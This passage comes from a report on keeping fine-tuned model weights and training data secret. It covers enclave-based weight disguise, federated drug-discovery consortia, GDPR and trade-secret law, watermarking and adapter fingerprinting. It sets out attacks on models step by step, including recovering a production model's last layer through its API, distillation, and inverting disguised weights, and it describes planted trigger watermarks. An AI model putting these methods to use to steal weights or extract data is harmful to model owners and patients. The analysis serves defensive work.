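Disguised weights can support fine-tuning as well. Frikha, Walha and colleagues (2025), a team at Huawei, designed *ObfuscaTune* for a model owner and a data owner who rent a cloud company's machines and want to keep both secrets from it. The enclave multiplies the text's embeddings X by a random matrix R, and the weights W by its inverse. The two cancel when the ordinary processor multiplies them:

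(XR)(R⁻¹W) = XW

About 5% of GPT2-XL's parameters stay in the enclave. On four question-answering datasets, the tuned model scored within one percentage point of a version tuned without protection. It scored 32.6% on one of them, WebQuestions, compared with 19.9% for offsite-tuning. Frikha and colleagues simulated the enclave with a second graphics processor, so their results are better evidence of accuracy than of speed.

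R has to be a rotation or reflection to keep rounding errors small. With arbitrary random matrices, the tuned model scored zero on WebQuestions. But rotating all the columns of a matrix together preserves their lengths and the angles between them. If a model related to the secret one is public, the cloud company could search for the rotation that best aligns the disguised weights with the public ones. That would approximately reveal R, and therefore both the weights and the text.

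Frikha and colleagues argue that infinitely many combinations of weights and text fit what the cloud company sees, so it can't identify the right one. This argument depends on the company having nothing to compare these combinations with. It may hold for a model that its owner trained from scratch and never published any version of, but it is much weaker for a tuned copy of an open model.

*LoREnc* removes the strongest components from a base model before sending it to a device, then restores them through the adapters. Secure hardware on the device holds part of each adapter as a key. The method removes only four components from each matrix by default, but this raised Llama 3's perplexity on Wikipedia text by almost 8,800. With the key and an adapter, the model performed the same as before, with less than 1% added computation.

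Retraining repairs some of the damage. In a test on the image generator Stable Diffusion, removing the components cut the score for how well its pictures matched their captions from 0.267 to 0.118. Training the damaged model on 100,000 examples raised the score to 0.231, recovering about three quarters of the loss. An authorised user may be a greater risk than an outsider, because the device has to add the missing components back during use. If it adds them outside the enclave, its owner could copy the complete tuned weights from memory. With several adapters, the owner could then try to recover the base model using Horwitz and colleagues' original attack.

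### What the answers give away

An enclave protects weights from the machine's owner, but users still receive the model's answers. If the training data included the hospital's notes, those answers may contain memorised text, which users at other hospitals can try to extract in the ways described earlier. They can also use the answers to copy the model.

In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that answers could even reveal exact properties of hidden weights. A language model's last layer multiplies an internal vector by a matrix to produce a score for every word in the vocabulary. Suppose the vector has two numbers and the vocabulary has three words. The score for "fever" is the first number, the score for "cough" is the second, and the score for "rash" is their sum. The vector (2, 3) gives the scores 2, 3 and 5, and the vector (4,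 1) gives 4, 1 and 5. An attacker who notices that the third score is always the sum of the first two can tell that the hidden vector has only two independent numbers, and can recover the final matrix except for the choice of coordinates.

Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layers of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, in this way for less than $20. They also found the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo's internal vectors and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI's interface let customers adjust the scores of chosen words and see some of the resulting probabilities, which was enough to reconstruct the full list of scores, though the interface didn't return it. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The attack recovered only one layer, which can't run as a model on its own.

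Distillation can copy far more of what a model does, using only ordinary text. Enclaves would not have stopped the campaign that OpenAI reported in September 2026, because the operators worked by exchanging messages with the models. OpenAI could investigate because those requests passed through its own service.

A company that puts its model on a customer's server sees much less of how the model is used. If prompts and answers never leave the customer's site, the company can't search them for signs of distillation. At an assumed speed of 1,000 tokens a second, one server would produce a billion tokens in less than 12 days. A contract can forbid training on the answers, as Apple's does, but the company would have trouble detecting a breach.

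The company still controls the software inside the enclave. It could limit how much text the model produces each day, or have a program in the enclave look for suspicious patterns and report only a warning. The hospital's prompts would then stay in the building, but the hospital would need to verify that the warnings contain nothing about its patients.

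## Joint drug-discovery models: contracts, law and proof of ownership

Several drug companies already fine-tune models together on data they keep secret from one another. They use ordinary federated learning and rely on contracts and hired intermediaries for much of the protection that enclaves or encryption could enforce. The data describe unpublished molecules, how they bind to proteins, and their results in laboratory tests. They contain no patient records.

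### Five companies tune an open model

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein. OpenFold3 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein together with the molecule attached to it. A consortium led by Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University built it to reconstruct AlphaFold3, a Google DeepMind model that cannot be used commercially. *OpenFold3 debuts as Apache-licensed protein co-folding model* (Buntz, 2025) reports that OpenFold3 carries the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The base weights are public, so the companies need to protect only their data and the tuned model.

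The main public archive of training data holds more than 240,000 protein structures, but only about 10,600 contain an approved or investigational drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Apheris, a Berlin company, runs federated projects for drug companies, which have thousands more such structures in their own files. AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson founded its Federated OpenFold3 Initiative, and Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined in October 2025, according to Apheris' *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors* (2025).

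Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes the training:

1. Each company converted its structures to a shared format and checked them on its own systems.
2. It trained OpenFold3 there on 16 Nvidia H100 processors.
3. After every ten training steps, it sent out an update of about 2 gigabytes.
4. The server waited for all five updates before combining them.

Apheris combines the companies' updates, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. Each round waits for every company, which slows training. If one company takes 24 seconds longer per round than the rest, 100 rounds take 40 minutes longer. Apheris accepted the delay so that companies with faster systems wouldn't have more influence on the model. Training ran for almost a month.

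The companies had set aside 1,056 structures for testing. Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* reports that on these, the share of molecules placed correctly rose from 28.9% to 46.8%, and the share of high-quality contact-region predictions from 35.6% to 52.1%. A position counts as correct if it is within 2 ångströms (roughly the width of an atom) of the measured one. The tuned model beat the best public model by 10 or 11 points on positions (Apheris gives both figures) and by 11 on contact regions.

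Apheris adds that the joint model beat every model tuned on a single company's data. This comparison matters most to a company deciding whether to join, but Apheris' summary gives no figures for it. The test structures also came from the same five companies, so the results may not carry over to other firms' molecules. More than half of the predicted positions were still wrong.

### What protects the structures and the tuned model

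Every participating company receives the complete tuned model. Apheris' *Co-folding models that hold up on your targets* explains that members can run it on their own infrastructure and tune it further. The participants own the weights under their contract. When the consortium was forming in 2025, it had no plans to share its model with anyone else, according to a *Nature* article quoted in Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold*.

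The structures stay in each company's own environment, and the training software makes only outbound connections. The other documented protections are limited. Apheris calls its method of combining updates "privacy-preserving", but doesn't mention secure aggregation or differential privacy in its account of the training. Without secure aggregation, Apheris could study each company's updates separately, so the companies would be relying on its neutrality and its contract.

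Apheris also says that tests with machine-learning attacks confirm that the models don't leak sensitive information. Its description of the network doesn't include the names of the attacks or their success rates.

The attacks on text described earlier don't transfer directly, because OpenFold3 produces coordinates instead of words. A rival could still test whether the model places a particular molecule suspiciously well, a form of membership inference. Even a few structures can noticeably change the model. After Apheris tuned OpenFold3 on ten structures of one protein, using less than $100 of computing, the model's predictions improved on 17 others it hadn't seen.

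The network now has nine members, five of which took part in the OpenFold3 work. Its next project, AISB Bind, will predict how strongly molecules bind to proteins. AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson are contributing structures, binding measurements and screening results.

### MELLODDY's private output layers

An earlier project, MELLODDY, kept part of each company's model private. Between 2019 and 2022, ten drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and Novartis, trained networks to predict how molecules would perform in laboratory tests. All ten shared a trunk, the layers that turn a description of a molecule into a list of numbers. Each company had its own output layer, which turned those numbers into predictions for that company's tests and never left its systems.

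This design hides what a company is working on. An output layer that predicts binding to an unusual protein, for example, would reveal the company's interest in that protein to competitors. The updates to the trunk still depend on the private layer, as in the two-layer example, so MELLODDY used secure aggregation to combine them.

The project's results paper, by Heyndrickx, Mervin and colleagues, covers more than 21 million molecules and 2.6 billion measurements. All ten companies' models improved. The gains were largest for drug safety and for how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug, and they levelled off as the data grew.

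A stolen trunk can't predict anything without an output layer, though a thief with some test results could train one. Private output layers would help the OpenFold3 partners less, because they all want the same output, a structure, and the output layer wouldn't reveal which proteins they study.

### Lilly's TuneLab

Eli Lilly alone owns the base models in TuneLab, which it launched on 9 September 2025 to give selected biotech firms access to models trained on its research data. Lilly says the data cost more than $1 billion to produce. In return, the firms contribute training on their own data, according to Fierce Biotech's *Eli Lilly invites biotechs to use its new AI platform*. Drug Discovery News' *Eli Lilly's AI platform could boost biotechs' productivity with a catch* lists 18 models at launch, including ones that predict the properties of small molecules and assess antibodies. Access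 is free and comes with no intellectual-property requirements.

The biotechs' copies of Lilly's models can run in different places. At the launch, Buntz (2025) reported that biotechs would run the models on their own infrastructure. In a version offered by the software company Revvity, the models run in the customer's section of Revvity's cloud (Revvity Signals, *TuneLab at Revvity Federated Learning Program*, 2026). Tamarind Bio, a technology partner for TuneLab 2.0, runs each member's models in a separate private area of its service.

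A biotech that runs a model on its own machines can presumably copy its weights, since none of these accounts mentions an enclave or disguised weights. In a hosted version, the biotech may see only predictions, but Lilly has to trust the host with the weights, and the biotech's molecules are also on the host's machines. Either way, a biotech could train its own model on the predictions unless its contract forbids this.

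It is also unclear who can see a biotech's updates. Drug Discovery News writes that Lilly combines them, but Tamarind says an outside company, Rhino Federated Computing, operates the federated learning environment. Revvity says updates are encrypted when they travel to Lilly's federation partner. Encryption stops outsiders from reading them in transit, but the recipient can decrypt them. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes the privacy controls on Rhino's platform as customisable, so it is unclear which ones TuneLab uses.

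| | Federated OpenFold3 | TuneLab |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Public | Belong to Lilly |
| Tuned weights | Go to every participating company | Go to Lilly and to the biotechs or their hosts |
| Server | Apheris | Rhino, though one account says Lilly combines the updates |
| Documented technical protection | Local training, outbound-only connections, attack tests | Local or private-cloud training, encrypted transfer |
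| Left to contract or trust | Handling of individual updates, and each company's care with its copy | Handling of individual updates, and copying by biotechs or hosts |

About a dozen startups had joined TuneLab by its launch, according to Buntz. The number has probably grown since then, because Revvity and Tamarind now offer it to their own customers. There seems to be no public measurement of how much the biotechs' contributions have improved Lilly's models. Lilly has only estimated that more than 90% of participants will benefit.

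The OpenFold3 partners jointly own what they make, while TuneLab's participants improve models that belong to Lilly, a much larger company in the same industry. Drug Discovery News warns that biotechs could become dependent on Lilly in the long run. Joining may still be worthwhile for a startup that has a few hundred measurements and can't train a comparable model itself.

### When a model counts as personal data

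Data-protection law has little bearing on these projects because protein structures contain no information about identifiable people. The hospital's notes do, so under the GDPR, patients can ask what the hospital holds about them and, in some circumstances, require the hospital to erase it. The hospital also needs a legal basis for passing their data on. These duties extend to a model trained on the notes if the model itself contains personal data.

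The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, dealt with this question in Opinion 28/2024. It rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, a model must meet two conditions:

- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant.
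- The likelihood of obtaining such data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident, is also insignificant.

Regulators must consider every method that the model's owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They judge each model separately and can ask how its developer selected the data and how well the model withstood attacks such as membership inference and reconstruction. They can also ask whether the developer used differential privacy, though the Board set no maximum for ε.

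Some of the tuned models described earlier, including those from which Guo and colleagues extracted personal details, would clearly not count as anonymous. If the hospital's adapter leaked as much, sending it to the company would disclose patient data, even though the notes themselves had stayed at the hospital. An adapter trained with strong differential privacy for each patient would be much more likely to count as anonymous.

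In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice made the definition of personal data depend more on who holds the data. It held that coded data can be personal for an organisation that can identify the people behind the codes, but not necessarily for a recipient with no realistic way to do so. The ruling might help the company if the hospital's adapter had memorised only patient codes, but not if the adapter could produce names and telephone numbers.

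In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a similar rule into the GDPR. In February 2026, the Board and the EU's data protection supervisor urged lawmakers not to adopt this change to the definition.

Courts have also considered in copyright cases whether a model contains its training data. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because its weights didn't store them. Neither ruling determines how the GDPR applies to an adapter. But memorisation was central to the Munich case, as it is to the Board's test, so a hospital has good reason to measure it before sharing weights.

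### Trade-secret law and copies of the weights

Model owners have no equivalent of the patients' rights. They rely mainly on trade-secret law, and they can lose its protection through carelessness. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive protects information only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. US federal law has similar requirements.

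OpenFold3's base weights can't qualify as a trade secret because anyone can download them. The weights that the five companies tuned jointly can qualify, since sharing a secret under a duty of confidentiality doesn't end its protection. But if one company leaves those weights on an open server and they become generally known, all five lose that protection.

The more copies of a model an owner distributes, the harder it is to show that it took reasonable steps to keep the model secret. Lilly can plausibly show this with a limited group of biotechs if it has confidentiality agreements, keeps records of access and requires partners to delete the models when they leave. Hosting the models instead of sending out files would strengthen its case. Google would have a much harder time claiming secrecy for keyboard models that it sends to millions of phones.

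The law requires only reasonable protection, so keeping the weights in an enclave or disguising them can have legal value even if a skilled attacker could defeat the measure. Either step helps to show that the owner treated the weights as secret, and makes it harder for someone who breaks in to argue that the copying was innocent.

The owner of stolen weights can sue the thief and anyone who knew, or should have known, that their copy was stolen. A court can order these defendants to stop using the weights, but an order against a few people does little once thousands of others have downloaded them.

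Trade-secret law generally permits reverse engineering. In the EU, someone who lawfully has a product may study and test it unless they have a legal duty not to. US law excludes reverse engineering from its definition of "improper means". A customer who trains a copy on a model's answers, or who solves for the weights from values that the protocol reveals, could use this as a defence.

Contracts therefore have to fill the gap. Apple, for example, bans using its model's output to train other models. US courts may sometimes go further. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to copy much of an insurance database could be improper, even though anyone could request single quotes from it for free. The owner of a model that someone else has distilled could make the same argument, but a model's answers are further removed from its weights than insurance quotes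 are from their database.

### Watermarks in jointly trained models

An owner who suspects that a model is a copy of their own still has to prove it. Watermarks and provenance tests can help identify a copy, but they don't prevent copying.

FedIPR, which Bowen Li, Lixin Fan and colleagues introduced in 2021, lets each client in ordinary federated learning put its own watermarks in the shared model. These can be patterns in the weights or secret inputs that trigger particular answers. Split federated learning makes this harder because a client holds only the first layers and can't mark the rest directly. RISE, the scheme Tang, Dai and colleagues propose in *Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning* (2025), therefore gives the clients and the server different marks.

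The server marks the weights in its own layers. It chooses a secret signature, a series of plus and minus signs, and a secret direction Mᵢ for each sign bᵢ. During training, it adds a penalty to the loss:

penalty = Σᵢ max(1 − bᵢ · yᵢ, 0), where yᵢ = Wᵢ · Mᵢ

Here Wᵢ is the set of weights that carries the i-th sign. The penalty is zero when every yᵢ has the correct sign and an absolute value of at least 1. In a simplified version, all the signs share two weights, (1, 2), and the server's target signature is plus, minus, plus.

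| Secret direction | Wanted sign | Result with weights (1, 2) | Result with weights (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | + | 3 | 4 |
| (1, −1) | − | −1 | −2 |
| (−5, 2) | + | −1 | 1 |

With the original weights, the third sign is wrong and the penalty is 2. Moving the weights to (1, 3) corrects the sign and removes the penalty. An unrelated model would match each sign about half the time, so it would have a one-in-eight chance of matching all three signs, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of matching 20.

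A client can't change the loss, so it marks its data. It adds a secret pattern to a few training pictures and labels them all with a class of its choice. If the finished model puts new pictures with that pattern in the same class, that is evidence that the client took part in training it. The client can check for this mark using only the model's answers, whereas the server needs a suspect model's weights to find its own signature.

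Tang and colleagues compared RISE with a version of FedIPR that they adapted to split learning. The table gives the percentage of marks they detected in ResNet-18, an image classifier, after training it on CIFAR-10.

| Clients | Trigger marks, RISE | Trigger marks, FedIPR | Weight marks, RISE | Weight marks, FedIPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 99.0 | 89.3 | 100 | 99.9 |
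| 50 | 93.9 | 67.1 | 100 | 95.4 |

RISE works better than FedIPR with many clients, though FedIPR wasn't designed for this setting. The paper also reports a much wider gap on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. But its RISE trigger rates for that dataset are identical to those for CIFAR-10 at every number of clients, which suggests a copying error.

The trigger marks were weaker on some harder tasks. Detection fell to 80% for ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet and to 70% for a smaller network, MobileNetV2, on CIFAR-100. Watermarking usually reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points, but it reduced DenseNet-121's accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet by 3.5 points.

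The marks in ResNet-18 were hard to remove. After up to 50 further passes of ordinary training, Tang and colleagues still detected more than 99.8% of both kinds of mark. Storing the weights as 8-bit numbers lowered trigger detection to 92% but also cut the model's accuracy from 82% to 64%. Deleting more than 60% of the weights hid the trigger marks but made the model useless.

These networks have at most about 11 million parameters. RISE also puts the server's signature in batch-normalisation layers, which models such as Llama don't have, so a version for language models would have to put it elsewhere. Each trigger mark is also a deliberate error, so a hospital would have to make sure that an ordinary patient's notes could never set one off.

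The marks also don't identify who leaked a model. If all five OpenFold3 partners had marked the joint model, a leaked copy would contain all five marks no matter who leaked it. Tang and colleagues leave tracing leaks to future work. The server could give each company a slightly different final copy, but companies that compared their copies would find the differences and might be able to remove them.

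### Tracing a stolen adapter

An owner that hasn't marked its adapter can look for traces of it in a suspicious service's answers. In August 2026, Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?*, proposed a method for adapters on public base models:

1. The auditor sends the same inputs to the service and to its own copy of the base model.
2. It subtracts the base model's scores from the service's scores.
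3. It summarises these differences over many inputs, including their size, their spread and how often the top answer changes.
4. A classifier compares the summaries from two services and estimates whether both use the same adapter.

Suppose the base model scores three possible answers at 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and the service scores them at 3.5, 0.2 and 0.6. The differences of 1.5, −0.8 and 0.1 come from the adapter, so they work somewhat like its fingerprint.

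Yao and colleagues tested this on rank-64 LoRA adapters for BERT. The adapters had the same design and task but came from separate training runs. On five adapters that the classifier hadn't seen, a true match scored higher than a false one 94% of the time. At a threshold that caught 95% of true matches during calibration, the classifier wrongly matched 10% of pairs from different adapters.

That error rate is too high for searching through many services. Suppose one of 100 services uses the stolen adapter. The test would probably find it, but it would also flag about ten services that don't use it, so only about one match in eleven would be right. A match could justify asking a court for permission to inspect the weights, but it wouldn't prove theft by itself. Yao and colleagues also consider five adapters too few to support claims across different platforms.

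The auditor must know exactly which base model the service uses, and the matching test needs the full scores for every answer, but most commercial services return only text or a label. In related tests, Yao and colleagues did no better than guessing when they used labels alone to identify the type of adapter, and freely generated text also worked poorly. This test would therefore probably miss a thief who sold discharge summaries as plain text.

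The same differences can help an attacker. With full scores, Yao and colleagues identified the type of adapter on RoBERTa in 21 of 24 cases, compared with 6 expected by chance. But knowing the type didn't reduce the number of queries needed to copy a model. An adapter trained with this knowledge reached 36% accuracy, while one made by first distilling the whole service reached 52% but took about four times as much training.

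An owner who still has the original adapter can check for an exact copy more simply, by running the same inputs through the original and the suspected copy and comparing the scores. Further training by the thief would change those scores. For a service that returns only text, a secret trigger phrase is more promising, provided the owner planted it before the theft.
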